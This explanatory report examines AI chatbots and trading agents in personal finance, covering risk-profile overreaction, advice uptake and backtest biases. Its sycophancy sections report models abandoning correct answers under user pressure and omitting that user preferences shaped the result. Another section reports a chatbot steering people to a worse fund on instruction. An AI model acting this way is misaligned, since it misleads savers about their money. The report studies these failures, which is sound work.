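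λ = (ρ − R²) / (1 − R²) = (0.47 − 0.21) / (1 − 0.21) = 0.33

Suppose the total variation in answers is 100 units, of which 47 are attitude and 53 are noise. The facts predict 21 units, all of them attitude. The answer itself adds the remaining 79 units, of which 26 are attitude, so attitude's share of them is 26/79, or 0.33.

The best estimate of someone's attitude then starts from what the facts predict, m, and moves a third of the way towards the answer:

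estimated attitude = m + λ(x − m)

The four answers can be numbered from 1, for no risk, to 4, for substantial risk. If a client's facts predict 1.8 and she answers 3, the estimate of her true attitude is 1.8 + 0.33 × 1.2 = 2.2. If she answers 2 the next time, the estimate is about 1.9. A one-level drop in her answer lowers the estimate by a third of a level, so an adviser who recommends 27 points more in stocks for each level of true attitude should lower the recommendation by 9 points.

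The models discounted the answer far less than this. Bakshi and colleagues added a line to some prompts saying that people's answers to this question are very reliable. Five of the seven models reacted to the answer about as strongly without that line as with it. Without it, Claude Haiku 5.5 showed 89% of the reaction and Claude Sonnet 5.5 showed 77%, compared with 33% under the theory. By this measure, the recommendations moved 2.4 to 3.3 times as far as they should have.

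That ratio depends on five assumptions:

- The answer is attitude plus noise, and the noise has nothing to do with the attitude.
- The noise is also unrelated to the client's age, income and other facts.
- The models' advice rises in a straight line with the answer and the facts.
- The correlation between the two answers measures how reliable an answer is.
- A model's reaction to a supposedly reliable answer shows how it thinks attitude should affect advice.

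The last two assumptions are the most doubtful. If some people really changed their attitude during the crisis, a single answer is more reliable than 0.47 suggests. With ρ at 0.57, the pooled figure from the laboratory study, the models still overreacted by a factor of 1.8 to 2.4. With ρ at 0.8, which is higher than any retest of a single risk question that the researchers know of, six models overreacted by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 was about right. The final assumption is doubtful because a model might ignore the added line, and its reaction would then not show how it treats a reliable answer.

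None of these assumptions affects the finding that the recommendation moves by 24 to 35 points when the answer changes. Bakshi and colleagues say they did not measure harm, because they observed recommendations and not what happened to anyone's money. The harm would depend on how people use the advice. If a saver asks every year and follows each reply, some of the errors will cancel out over time, although she may pay trading costs and taxes. A saver who asks once and keeps the portfolio for thirty years could be stuck with one based on whatever she happened to answer that day.

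### Warnings work worse than questions

Bakshi and colleagues tried warning the models that about four in ten people choose a different answer a couple of years later. The warning reduced the average swing by 4 to 9 points in six of the seven models. But the models made up for the lost information mainly by relying more on age, and they moved everyone towards a middling portfolio. For clients who had refused to take any financial risk, the average recommendation rose from 4% in stocks to 22%, and those whose caution is genuine would have good reason to object.

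Giving the models a client's answers to three more investment questions, such as how likely she would be to put 10% of her income into a growth fund, made their advice more cautious. The advice also became more similar across clients, so the variation in advice to the same client barely shrank relative to the variation between clients.

Asking the client worked much better. For 200 of the households, the researchers showed the model a previous answer and a new one that differed by one level. When the model had to advise at once, the change moved its recommendation by 33.5 points on average. When the adviser first asked about the difference, and the client explained that she had picked the wrong statement and her previous answer still held, the movement fell to 1.9 points. If the client instead confirmed that she had changed her mind, the recommendation moved slightly further than it had without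 the question. The warning note could not distinguish a mistake from a genuine change, and it cut the response to a genuine change by about half.

This test was close to a best case because the researchers supplied the question and the scripted clients gave perfectly clear replies. It doesn't show that a chatbot would ask the question unprompted. The method also needs an earlier answer to compare with, which a first-time user doesn't have.

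For new clients, an adviser could average several questions that measure the same attitude. If each has reliability ρ, a standard formula gives the reliability of the average of k of them:

kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Combining the answers to three questions, each with a reliability (ρ) of 0.47, would raise reliability to 0.73. Bakshi and colleagues suggest this remedy but did not test it. Their three investment questions were about particular products, so they are not repeated measurements of one attitude.

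### Human advisers vary in other ways

Some evidence suggests that human advisers react less than language models to a client's answer about risk, although Bakshi and colleagues do not claim that people give steadier advice. They cite *From Humans to Algorithms*, a 2026 working paper by Matthias Rumpf, Michael Haliassos and two co-authors, which compared one language model with professional and lay advisers. The model's advice was about three times as sensitive to the client's declared risk tolerance. Noise in the client's answer would therefore affect a human adviser's recommendation less, but the same would be true of an adviser who gave every client much the same portfolio.

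Human advice varies more with the choice of adviser. *Do Financial Advisors Have Different Beliefs than Lay People?* (Rumpf, Haliassos and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier experiment without language models. Advisers responded to clients' characteristics broadly as portfolio theory recommends, but their own characteristics and portfolios also influenced them. The University of Zurich describes a study in which bankers from one Swiss bank rated the risk profiles of ten clients on a scale from 1 to 5. ChatGPT-4 and Google's Bard rated the same clients 16 times each. The bankers' scores varied more than the chatbots'. The study compared many bankers with repeated runs of two old models, so it doesn't show whether a single banker would give the same client a different score the next week.

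The choice of model matters as well. *One Advisor for the Whole World?* posed the same portfolio problem in 21 countries, each time in the local language. The explanations referred to local conditions, but the recommendations depended on which model the household consulted and hardly differed from country to country.

The same person may get different advice partly because models have different default attitudes to risk. In *Investor risk profiles of large language models*, Cho, Bae and Kim (2026) had three models from 2024 fill in a questionnaire that the broker Charles Schwab uses for its customers. They told each model to suppose it was an individual investor and repeated the exercise 100 times. GPT-4o had an average risk score of 24.7, which counts as moderately aggressive, while Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 20.0 and Llama 3.1 averaged 19.7. Gemini's score was the same all 100 times, and GPT-4o's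 varied the most.

All three models adjusted when the prompt described the investor, with risk scores around 10 for a risk-averse person and between 34 and 39 for a risk-seeking one. The defaults probably matter most when a user doesn't mention risk. Cho and colleagues tested how the models fill in a questionnaire, but did not check whether a model with a bolder profile also recommends bolder portfolios to others.

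Details with no bearing on the decision can change the advice too. Choukhmane and colleagues found this with gender labels. *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong* (Zheng, 2026) found it with pictures, by showing models an unrelated image before they chose between a safe asset and a risky one. Positive images raised the share of risky choices by 16.8 percentage points, but the models' estimates of the probability that the risky asset was good hardly changed and stayed close to the correct values. A user could therefore check a model's stated reasoning about the odds and find no error, even though an irrelevant picture had shifted the recommendation.

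### Telling customers what they want to hear

Clients decide how much risk they are willing to take, so a model that follows their stated preference is not necessarily being sycophantic. Sycophancy is a problem when the user is wrong. The Which? test, in which ChatGPT and Copilot failed to notice a false £25,000 ISA allowance, may be an example, although they could have missed the error for other reasons.

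*The Price of Agreement* (Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on questions with correct answers about companies' financial filings. After a model replied, the researchers disputed its answer and asked it to try again. In another version, they also proposed a wrong answer. On FinanceBench, one set of these questions, most models resisted this pressure fairly well. GPT-5.2 got 87% right at first, 91% after the researchers disputed its answers, and 87% when they also proposed a wrong one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was much easier to sway. It also got 87% right at first, but 72% after the researchers disputed its answers and 45% when they also proposed a wrong one.

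Most models did far worse when the pressure was indirect. Zhao and colleagues added descriptions of the user's beliefs, preferences and past behaviour to the prompt, written to favour a wrong answer. GPT-5.2's score fell from 87% to 49% on the same questions, and Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 83% to 24%. On a harder set of questions, where models had to find the evidence themselves, the descriptions did not affect Claude Opus 4.5, but the other seven models did worse.

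Some of these departures could count as personalisation, if the user wants the analysis done her way. In that case the model should disclose that her preferences affected the result. GPT-5.2 omitted this disclosure in about three quarters of its wrong answers on FinanceBench. Using a second language model to remove biased preferences from the prompt raised GPT-5.2's score to 67%, still 20 points below its original score.

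These were questions for financial analysts, so the percentages don't apply to a saver asking about a pension. But personal finance chatbots increasingly hold the kind of background information that caused the problem. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) studied the same effect outside finance. They gave 14 models messages containing claims that often called for correction, with or without a paragraph about the user. A description that matched the user, placed directly before the message, raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A description of another person had little effect, so the extra text alone did not cause the increase.

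The way people write also affects the advice they get. Without any description of the user, the models agreed inappropriately in 34% of cases when the user seemed closed to disagreement, and in 14% when the user seemed open to it. An investor who says a share can't lose is therefore less likely to hear an objection than one who asks what could go wrong.

Users can also seek agreement on purpose. In *The double-edged mind*, Damm, Bauer and colleagues (2026) ran an investment experiment with 374 people, who had a chatbot, a search engine or no extra source of information. The researchers first led participants to hold certain beliefs. Those with a chatbot could use it to confirm and strengthen these beliefs, even though the chatbot itself was not biased.

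Sycophancy may affect decisions less than the model's flattering language suggests. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment with a wide range of decision tasks, chosen in advance. The ordinary version of the model wrote measurably sycophantic responses, but people's choices moved closer together on average and became more accurate on tasks with a correct answer. Their choices should have moved apart if the model had simply reinforced what each person already thought. A version that the researchers made more sycophantic weakened this convergence but did not reverse it.

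Researchers also disagree about whether competition will make the problem worse. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* found little evidence that users' choices push models towards more harmful flattery. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had people discuss a real quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot. Participants rated the sycophantic version's replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Someone who has just put her savings into a falling share may want to hear that she was right, as people in a quarrel do.

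## Do people follow the advice, and does it help them?

Advice affects an investor's returns only if she follows it. In the FCA's survey, 38% of young investors thought it was fine to base an investment decision on AI alone, but survey answers are a poor guide to what people do with their money. Better evidence comes from records of real trading and from experiments in which people saw a model's advice and could then change their choices.

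### Four hundred pension savers

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, recruited 400 employees in South Korea, aged 35 to 55, who choose how their own workplace pensions are invested. Each participant divided an imaginary pension among eleven products, using a table of past returns and risk ratings. They then saw the table again, with an AI system's recommended percentages next to their own, and could change their allocation. Participants earned a bonus of up to 30,000 won (about $20), based on a computer simulation of how their final portfolio would grow until they turned 60.

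Each participant saw one of two recommendations, chosen at random. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo wrote one and GPT-4o wrote the other, using the same prompt and table, but GPT-4 Turbo recommended putting 60% of the money into high-risk products and GPT-4o recommended 20%. Participants knew that the advice came from an AI system, but not which model.

To measure how much of this difference reached people's portfolios, Choi and colleagues placed every portfolio on a scale. GPT-4o's recommendation, c, is at 0 and GPT-4 Turbo's, t, is at 1. A portfolio p has the position

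a(p) = (t − c) · (p − c) / |t − c|²

Each letter stands for a list of eleven percentages, and the dot means multiplying the two percentages for each product and adding up the results. On average, the two groups would have finished 1 apart if everyone had copied the advice and about 0 apart if everyone had ignored it. They finished 0.37 apart (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.43).

About a fifth of the participants changed nothing. Of those who revised, 95% moved towards the recommendation, on average about halfway. People treat advice from other people similarly, moving towards it but giving too much weight to their own first judgment.

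Choi and colleagues found that when the advice a participant received put 10 points more into a product than she had, her holding rose by 3.7 points on average. To check whether participants would have moved towards any sensible portfolio once they had a second chance to think, they ran a placebo comparison using another model's advice, which the participant had not seen. The same 10-point gap then changed her holding by 0.01 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

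The experiment took place in spring 2024, and both models are long out of date, but that matters little here because the result concerns how people react to a column of percentages from an unnamed AI system. A bigger limitation is that the pension was imaginary and people received the advice only once, without a conversation. People who seek advice may also follow it more closely than people who receive it in a survey.

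If savers respond the same way to other advice, the swings of 24 to 35 points that Bakshi and colleagues measured in recommendations would move savers' actual stock shares by 9 to 13 points.

### More risk or less, but no better reward for it

GPT-4 Turbo's advice raised the expected return and the risk of people's portfolios, while GPT-4o's advice lowered both. The table compares the gap between the two recommendations with the gap between the two groups' final portfolios.

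| Measure | GPT-4 Turbo's advice minus GPT-4o's | Final portfolios, same comparison | Share passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected yearly return | 3.1 points | 1.2 points | 39% |
| Standard deviation | 6.3 points | 2.1 points | 34% |
| Money in high-risk products | 40 points | 13.7 points | 34% |
| Sharpe ratio | −0.07 | 0.01 (could be chance) | None detectable |

Neither model's advice significantly improved the Sharpe ratio, the return earned for each unit of risk. The starting average was about 0.48, and the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.06 to 0.08, so a smaller benefit remains possible. The ratios also depend on the assumption that the eleven products move independently. If each pair instead has a correlation of 0.2, GPT-4 Turbo's recommendation has a higher Sharpe ratio than the other model's.

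The choice of model affected how much risk these savers took but did not make them better at investing. Someone who owns no shares has more to gain. In an experiment by Damm and colleagues, chatbots drew more people into the stock market.

Advice can also make people's judgments worse. Çelebi (2025), in *AI made executives worse at stock picking*, describes an experiment in which more than 300 managers and executives predicted stock prices. Those who consulted ChatGPT became more optimistic and less accurate than those who talked with their peers.

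### Do people trust software more than a person?

Psychologists have found that people sometimes resist algorithms and sometimes prefer them. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to rely less on an algorithm than on a person, even when the algorithm does better. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in 2015 that people avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, but in 2018 they found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its output, even slightly. In 2019, Logg, Minson and Moore reported algorithm appreciation, the tendency to rely more on an algorithm than on a person.

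Savers can adjust a chatbot's advice, for example by buying less of a fund than it suggests. They also rarely catch the chatbot in a clear mistake, because a poor stock allocation may take a decade to show and even then looks much like bad luck. Both conditions probably make people less averse to using a chatbot for long-term saving. Someone who asks which share will rise this week finds out much sooner whether the chatbot was wrong.

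Studies of financial advice are split as well, partly because they ask people to trust different things:

- In a study of 3,600 Americans by Gertjan Verdickt and Francesco Stradi, participants trusted human analysts' forecasts for the S&P 500 more than AI forecasts, according to the University of Auckland's *Do investors trust AI for stock market predictions?* (2024). Women, Democrats and people who knew more about AI responded more to the AI forecasts.
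- A 2025 experiment by Merkle, which Greubel and colleagues cite, found that people were more likely to follow ChatGPT's investment recommendations than a financial professional's.
- In an experiment for the Ontario Securities Commission, people most closely followed a human adviser who used an AI tool. Their allocations strayed from the suggestion 9% less than with a human alone and 6% less than with AI alone, the Behavioural Insights Team's *Artificial Intelligence and Retail Investing* (2024) reports.

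A field experiment with 137 bank customers fits the Ontario result. HEC Paris reports that customers followed AI advice more closely when a banker was involved, especially for high-risk decisions, and earned better returns. The bankers did not noticeably lower the quality of the advice. Verdickt and Stradi's participants, by contrast, responded less to human analysts once those analysts used AI. The results could differ because a banker can explain a recommendation and answer questions about it, while an anonymous forecast gives people little reason to trust whoever made it, but none of these experiments tested that explanation.

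### What makes a chatbot persuasive?

In their funds experiment, Greubel and colleagues compare a chatbot with human advisers on a question that has a correct answer. Participants first chose how much to invest in each of six periods, then picked one of two providers of the same index fund. Provider A charged 2 units per purchase and took 9% of the final value, while Provider B charged 6 units and took 3%. For someone investing 45 units per period, A is better, because it leaves 43 × 0.91 = 39.1 units before market returns, compared with 39 × 0.97 = 37.8 for B. Above about 67 units per period, B is better, regardless of market returns.

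| Source of advice | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87% | 34% |
| Chatbot presented as the bank's | 90% | 35% |
| Human without financial training, paid a commission | 80% | 49% |

Without advice, 64% chose the better fund. The chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, swayed people more than the human advisers did, both toward the better fund and toward the worse one. In a smaller test, professional advisers came closer to the chatbot's level of influence but did not match it. When the researchers asked GPT-5 mini neutrally which fund was better, it was right 99% of the time. The model could therefore identify the better fund, and it recommended the worse one because it was instructed to.

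A warning about the bank's interest made no measurable difference, though the warning was weak. Participants learned that another person, playing the bank, would receive a bonus based on their choice, but not which choice would trigger the bonus.

There is little evidence that the chatbot's fluent and confident style explains its advantage over the human advisers. The chatbot and the advisers exchanged similar numbers of messages with investors, used similar arguments and gave clear recommendations about equally often. The chatbot wrote longer replies in more analytical language, but these differences explained little of its advantage. A score for persuasiveness explained much more, but GPT-5 mini assigned that score and may score text in its own style more highly.

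Choi and colleagues tested one part of this directly by adding a short explanation to half of their recommendations. People's portfolios differed by about 41% as much as the recommendations did with the explanation and 32% as much without it, but this gap could easily be due to chance. Neither experiment varied how confident the wording sounded while keeping the advice the same, as a proper test would.

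### Customers who overrule the adviser

Evidence from real customers of an AI adviser is only starting to appear. Choukhmane and colleagues cite *AI meets DIY* (2026), a study by Austin Moss, Jackie Wegner and Sarah Zechman of data from an AI-powered investment adviser. The adviser's users acted on its recommendations, and those who intervened more had worse risk-adjusted returns.

Customers who often intervene may do worse for reasons other than the intervention itself, because they choose when to step in and may differ from other customers. They may trade too much or prefer exciting shares, and might have done worse with any adviser. Some may also intervene because their portfolio has already fallen.

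The Korean experiment offers some evidence that these are different people. After making their choices, 27% of participants believed that their original portfolio had both a higher expected return and a lower risk than the recommendation, but this was true for only 3%. Those who were wrong changed their portfolios as much as everyone else, but moved only 14% of the way to the recommended portfolio, compared with 26% for the others. Some of them may have formed the belief afterwards, to justify a decision they had made.

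A laboratory experiment on robo-advice also gives some support to the idea that intervention does harm. People did better when the software carried out its recommendations unless they overrode them than when it only advised them. But automatic execution protects people from procrastination as well as from their own bad ideas, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. To measure the effect of overriding the advice, researchers would have to compare each customer's results with what the unaltered recommendations would have earned over the same period.

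Savers can benefit from automated advice even when they keep the final say. Bianchi and Brière (2026) studied a robo-adviser in employee savings plans that left the decisions to the savers. Its users paid more attention to their portfolios, invested more and held more shares. Their risk-adjusted returns also rose, even after the researchers corrected for who had chosen to sign up. The gains were larger for people with small portfolios and came mostly from rebalancing. GPT-5.2 rarely recommended rebalancing in the simulations by Choukhmane and colleagues, so savers who rely on a chatbot may miss the advice that helped the robo-adviser's users most.

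### Trading when ChatGPT is down

ChatGPT's outages provide a natural experiment because their timing is unrelated to the stock market. If investors rely on the chatbot, their trading should change when it stops working. Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market* describes how Lin Pengkai and two colleagues at Singapore Management University studied eight major outages during American trading hours between February and August 2023. Trading volume fell by roughly 10%, and the drop was sharper for companies that published news that day. It came about 30 minutes after an outage began, which suggests that people used ChatGPT to research trades, not to place orders.

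Professional investors accounted for more of the drop than ordinary ones. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) found that, for ordinary investors alone, volume fell by 5.6% and the number of trades by 6.3%.

A fall in trading volume during outages shows that investors use the chatbot, but they could be asking it to summarise a company report and then making up their own minds. *How Stock Market Participants Use Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Ecker, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.7 million stock-related questions to a Chinese platform and found a wide range of topics and tasks, with more questions around company announcements. The direction of trades is better evidence of whether people follow the answers. According to WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025), ordinary investors' trades began to line up with AI sentiment about companies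 almost immediately after ChatGPT's release, but stopped doing so during outages.

None of this shows whether the trades made money for the people who placed them. The researchers disagree about who benefits. The WashU team sees ordinary investors catching up with professionals, while Lin and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT increased the professionals' advantage. The outages in Lin's study date from 2023, and a user whose chatbot fails today can switch to another.

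### Counting the losses

The most quoted figure on losses comes from a 2025 survey by Pearl.com, a professional services platform. Of 2,000 American adults, 19% said they had lost more than $100 by following a chatbot's financial advice, according to PBS News' *When managing your money, take a chatbot's 'confidence' with a grain of salt* (2026).

The figure can't show that chatbots leave people worse off. It has no comparison group of people who followed a human adviser, a newspaper tip or their own instincts. It also leaves out gains, and anyone who invests in shares will sometimes be down by $100. A sound $10,000 portfolio can fall by that much, or 1%, in a day. Respondents judged for themselves whether the advice caused the loss, and people may blame a chatbot for a bad result but credit themselves for a good one. Pearl.com also has a commercial interest in the answer, since doubts about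 free chatbots could send customers to paid professionals.

The figure is also surprisingly high. Surveys that Choukhmane and colleagues cite suggest that around half of American adults use these tools for financial guidance. If 19% of all adults had lost money this way, they would make up almost four in ten users, a group that includes people who only asked for help with a budget.

Few individual cases of people acting on a chatbot's advice are well documented. To show that the advice led to the decision, an investigator would need the full conversation, the account statements and some evidence of what the person would otherwise have done. For example, a saver who bought a falling share after asking a chatbot about it may already have decided to buy it.

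## Why do backtests make trading agents look skilled?

People who consider letting a trading agent manage their money usually have only its past results to go on, and many of those results come from backtests, which simulate how a trading method would have done on past data. A program gives the model the old prices and news one day at a time and works out what its orders would have earned. *Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) cites several agents built on language models whose backtests showed double- or triple-digit yearly returns.

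Five things other than skill can produce high returns in a backtest: news that reaches the agent before its publication, the model's memory of the test period, a list of shares that leaves out failed companies, a rising market, and luck. Researchers who controlled for several of these have found little sign of skill in the agents they tested.

### Evening news at afternoon prices

A backtest can make a trading agent look skilled by using information that was not available at the time of the simulated trade, an error called look-ahead bias. For example, many backtests match news to prices by calendar date, but many companies publish their results soon after regular trading in American shares stops at 16:00 New York time. Suppose a company's shares close at $100, it reports good results at 16:05, and the shares open at $104 the next morning. The backtest matches the 16:05 headline to the 16:00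 price, so the simulated trader buys at $100 and gains 4%. A real trader who buys at the next opening pays $104 and misses that gain.

Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, measured the effect with a simple rule that needs no language model. The rule buys a share for one day after a headline says the company beat estimates or raised its outlook. If the headline says the company missed estimates or cut its outlook, the rule sells the share short, which means selling borrowed shares and buying them back later, at a profit if the price has fallen.

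On data from 2026, with headlines matched by date and trades running from close to close, the rule earned 32.0 basis points (0.32%) per trade, or $32 on a $10,000 trade. Wang then released each headline at the minute it was published and had the rule trade from the next opening price. This time the rule lost 6.7 basis points per trade, or $6.70 on $10,000. The 178 headlines that came out after the close caused the difference. Trades on them earned an average of 103.0 basis points when headlines were matched by date and lost 8.3 when they were replayed by publication time.

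Wang also built a test for such leaks. It replaces every price and headline after a chosen day with random ones and replays the agent's run. If anything in the model's prompts up to that day changes, information from the future has leaked into them. Wang's agents made decisions only every fifth trading day. When the test used fixed days between those decisions, it missed every one-day leak that Wang had planted in the 2026 runs. When it used the decision days instead, it caught all 48 planted leaks.

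### The model's memory of the test period

Correct timestamps in a backtest don't remove what a model learned in training. On 28 July 2020 Kodak announced a $765 million government loan to make drug ingredients, and the next day its shares rose by as much as 318%. The training text of a later model almost certainly contains both the announcement and reports of the jump. If a backtest gives that model the announcement and the model recommends buying, the recommendation is weak evidence of good judgment.

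Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, measured this kind of memory in Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. They gave the model only a company's name, its ticker symbol and a date, and asked whether the share went up or down that day. The model could also answer "unknown". From the probabilities that the model gave to these answers, the researchers calculated

recall score = P(up) + P(down)

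For Kodak on 29 July 2020, the model gave "up" a probability of 0.9999. For 2012 to 2023, about 23% of the recall scores were 0.95 or higher, and in about 42% of cases the model put nearly all the probability on "unknown". For 2024, after the model's December 2023 training cutoff, none of the 7,806 recall scores was above 0.0001.

A high score shows only that the model commits to an answer, so Gao and colleagues also tested whether memory improves its forecasts. They had the model rate real headlines as good, neutral or bad for the share price. In simplified form, they then fitted

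next-day return = b₁ × rating + b₂ × recall + b₃ × (rating × recall) + error

If b₃ is positive, the ratings predict returns better on dates that the model recalls. The coefficient was positive up to 2023 and indistinguishable from zero in 2024. Before the cutoff, a rating one step higher was associated with an average next-day return 0.21 percentage points higher. An increase of one standard deviation in the recall score raised this difference by 0.067 percentage points, or about a third.

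Newer models have also memorized past market moves. Wang asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna how individual shares moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. The rank correlation between its guesses and the real moves was 0.69, where 1 means a perfect ordering and 0 means no relation. For periods after its training cutoff, the correlation was 0.25, which could be due to chance.

In *Profit Mirage*, Li and colleagues tested five published trading agents running on GPT-4o, whose training text ends in October 2023. The agents traded Nasdaq-100 companies over one period before that cutoff (April to September 2021) and one after it (July to December 2024). The market rose by similar amounts in both periods, 13.8% and 13.4%, but the agents' Sharpe ratios were 51% to 62% lower in 2024. In a separate test on dates before the cutoff, the researchers altered the prices, news and indicators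 in the prompts, and 69% to 82% of the agents' predictions stayed the same.

Memory may explain only part of that fall in Sharpe ratios. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) proves that scores alone can't separate memory from skill or from more up-to-date knowledge. It tested five leading models on forecasting questions whose answers became known only after the models' cutoffs, so the models could not have memorised the answers. Four of the five still did better on the earlier questions, probably because their knowledge was less out of date. GPT-4o's knowledge was at least eight months old in the second *Profit Mirage* test, so outdated knowledge may also have contributed to the fall.

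Zhang and Stadie recommend looking for a sudden change in accuracy at the training cutoff, or comparing the model with one whose training ended before the test period. They also show that a faint memory can greatly inflate a score. If an honest forecast gives an event a 50% chance and the event happens, the squared error is 0.25. A partial memory that moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 75%, cuts the squared error by three quarters, to 0.0625.

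Another approach tries to keep models from remembering what happened after the period being tested. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes research that trained a separate model for each year, using only text from before that year's end. A strategy based on these models' forecasts had a Sharpe ratio of 0.95, compared with 1.53 and 1.76 for two unrestricted models. At least 54% to 62% of the unrestricted models' apparent ability to predict returns was therefore genuine.

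Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, instead reduce the influence of the model's memories as it writes its answers. They run the model once with the financial data and once with a prompt designed to bring up those memories, then subtract some of the second result from the first. In tests with five small models and five very large companies, this lowered the average return for 2010 to 2020 by up to 67%. For 2025, which the models could not remember, the average Sharpe ratio of the three larger models changed by no more than 0.10.

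### Lists that contain only winners

A backtest that starts in 2020 but picks from a list of the largest companies in 2026 also uses information from the future, because the list leaves out companies that shrank or went bankrupt in between. Wang's own list of 56 companies has this problem. Held in equal amounts, they returned 40.1% in 2020, compared with 17.2% for a fund that tracks the S&P 500. An agent that picked shares from the list at random and held them all year would have beaten the market by about 23 percentage points on average.

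Early tests of trading agents used even shorter lists. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that FinMem's developers tested it on five shares over six months, and TradingAgents' developers used three shares over three months. To test agents more fairly, the paper introduces a system called FINSABER, which covers 2004 to 2024. For each test period, it starts from the companies that were in the S&P 500 at the time, including those that later left the stock exchange, and picks shares from them by a fixed method.

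Neither of the two agents tested, FinMem and FinAgent, did well. On randomly picked shares, buying and holding had a Sharpe ratio of 0.32, compared with 0.09 for FinAgent and −0.25 for FinMem. On shares picked because they had recently risen, FinAgent earned 14.0% a year, more than the 9.9% from buying and holding. But its Sharpe ratio was 0.10, compared with 0.38 for buying and holding, so a few very good periods may have produced much of its return.

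The agents also took too little risk in good years and too much in bad ones. In years when the S&P 500 rose by at least 20%, buying and holding had a Sharpe ratio of 0.61, while FinAgent's was 0.12. In years when the index fell by at least 20%, the ratios were −0.28 for buying and holding and −0.38 for FinAgent. FinMem did worse than FinAgent in both cases.

The agents ran on models such as GPT-4o, whose training text covers most of these two decades. Anything the models had memorized about the period should have helped the agents, which makes their poor results more convincing. But both agents used models that are now several generations old, so the results may not hold for newer agents.

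### Splitting a return into exposure and alpha

Almost any portfolio of shares makes money in a rising market. To separate this from skill, researchers use a regression, a method that finds the numbers that best relate the portfolio's returns to the market's. FINSABER uses a simple version:

R_s − R_f = α + β(R_m − R_f) + ε

Here R_s is the strategy's return, R_m the market's return and R_f the risk-free rate. β is the strategy's market exposure. The chatbot portfolios that Carlin and colleagues collected had a β of 1.6, meaning they tended to move 1.6% for every 1% move in the market. ε is the random part of each day's return, which averages zero. α, or alpha, is the average return left over, which researchers use to measure skill.

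A strategy can also favour a type of share that happens to be doing well. Wang's regression therefore has four exposures:

R_s − R_f = α + β₁ × market + β₂ × size + β₃ × growth + β₄ × momentum + ε

- Market is the return of an S&P 500 fund minus that of short-term government debt.
- Size is the return of small companies minus that of the S&P 500 fund.
- Growth is the return of the Nasdaq-100 minus that of the S&P 500 fund.
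- Momentum is the return of the shares that have recently done best minus that of the shares that have done worst.

Suppose that in one year the S&P 500 fund returns 20%, the Nasdaq-100 returns 28% and government debt pays 4%. The market then returns 16 points more than the risk-free rate, and growth stocks return 8 points more than the market. An agent earns 23%, with a market exposure of 1, a growth exposure of 0.5 and no exposure to size or momentum. Its exposures account for 1 × 16 + 0.5 × 8 = 20 points above the risk-free rate, but it earned only 19, so its alpha is −1. The agent beat the market by three points, but an investor with the same exposures and no skill would have earned 24%.

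In FINSABER, FinAgent's alpha was 6.6% a year when it traded shares that had recently risen, but the returns varied so much that this result could easily be chance (p = 0.35). Neither agent had a statistically significant alpha.

Some agents save lessons from past trades and rely more on a lesson when the decisions that used it made money. *MemTrial* (Wu, Cai and Wang, 2026) found that the credit lessons earned this way had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the return of a portfolio that held every asset in equal amounts, so the lessons mostly got credit for the market's moves. The paper also measured what each lesson contributed by having the agent draft the same decision with and without it. That contribution was almost unrelated to the credit. On two of the paper's benchmarks, every agent that learned from experience in the usual way did worse than the equal portfolio.

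### How much luck is in one run?

A single backtest is a small sample. In Wang's study, two runs of the same model over the same period that differed only in the random seed, the number that sets a program's random choices, ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. The best and worst models of 2026 were only 8.7 points apart, so a ranking based on one run of each could easily put them in the wrong order.

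Choosing the best of many attempts also makes agents look more skilled than they are. Suppose a developer tests 20 prompts that give an agent no trading skill, and each has an independent 5% chance of producing a statistically significant good result. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If the developer publishes only that result, readers see a convincing backtest of an agent with no skill. Live competitions avoid look-ahead bias, but nobody can rerun the same trading day to measure how much of a result was luck.

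### Ninety-one runs, no significant alpha

Wang's benchmark tries to deal with four of the five problems, all except the list of surviving winners. It tests agents on the American stock market's rise from January to November 2026, its long fall in 2022, and its crash and recovery in 2020. The agent starts with $100,000 and may hold up to ten of the 56 companies. After every fifth trading day, the model gets market readings, price indicators and recent headlines for each share, and replies with a list of orders. The orders go through at the next opening price, with trading costs.

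Wang ran each period both with real names and "blind", replacing company names and dates to make them harder to recognise. The table compares the average returns of the blind runs with those of two simple strategies.

| Model or strategy | 2026 rise | 2022 fall | 2020 crash and recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +7.8% | −3.7% | +0.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +6.3% | −8.4% | +13.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +7.2% | −5.3% | +16.9% |
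| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +8.1% | +0.4% | +25.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +2.4% | +1.4% | +7.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.6% | −1.6% | +10.6% |
| S&P 500 fund | +12.1% | −18.6% | +17.2% |
| Trend-following rule | +19.0% | −5.9% | +67.4% |

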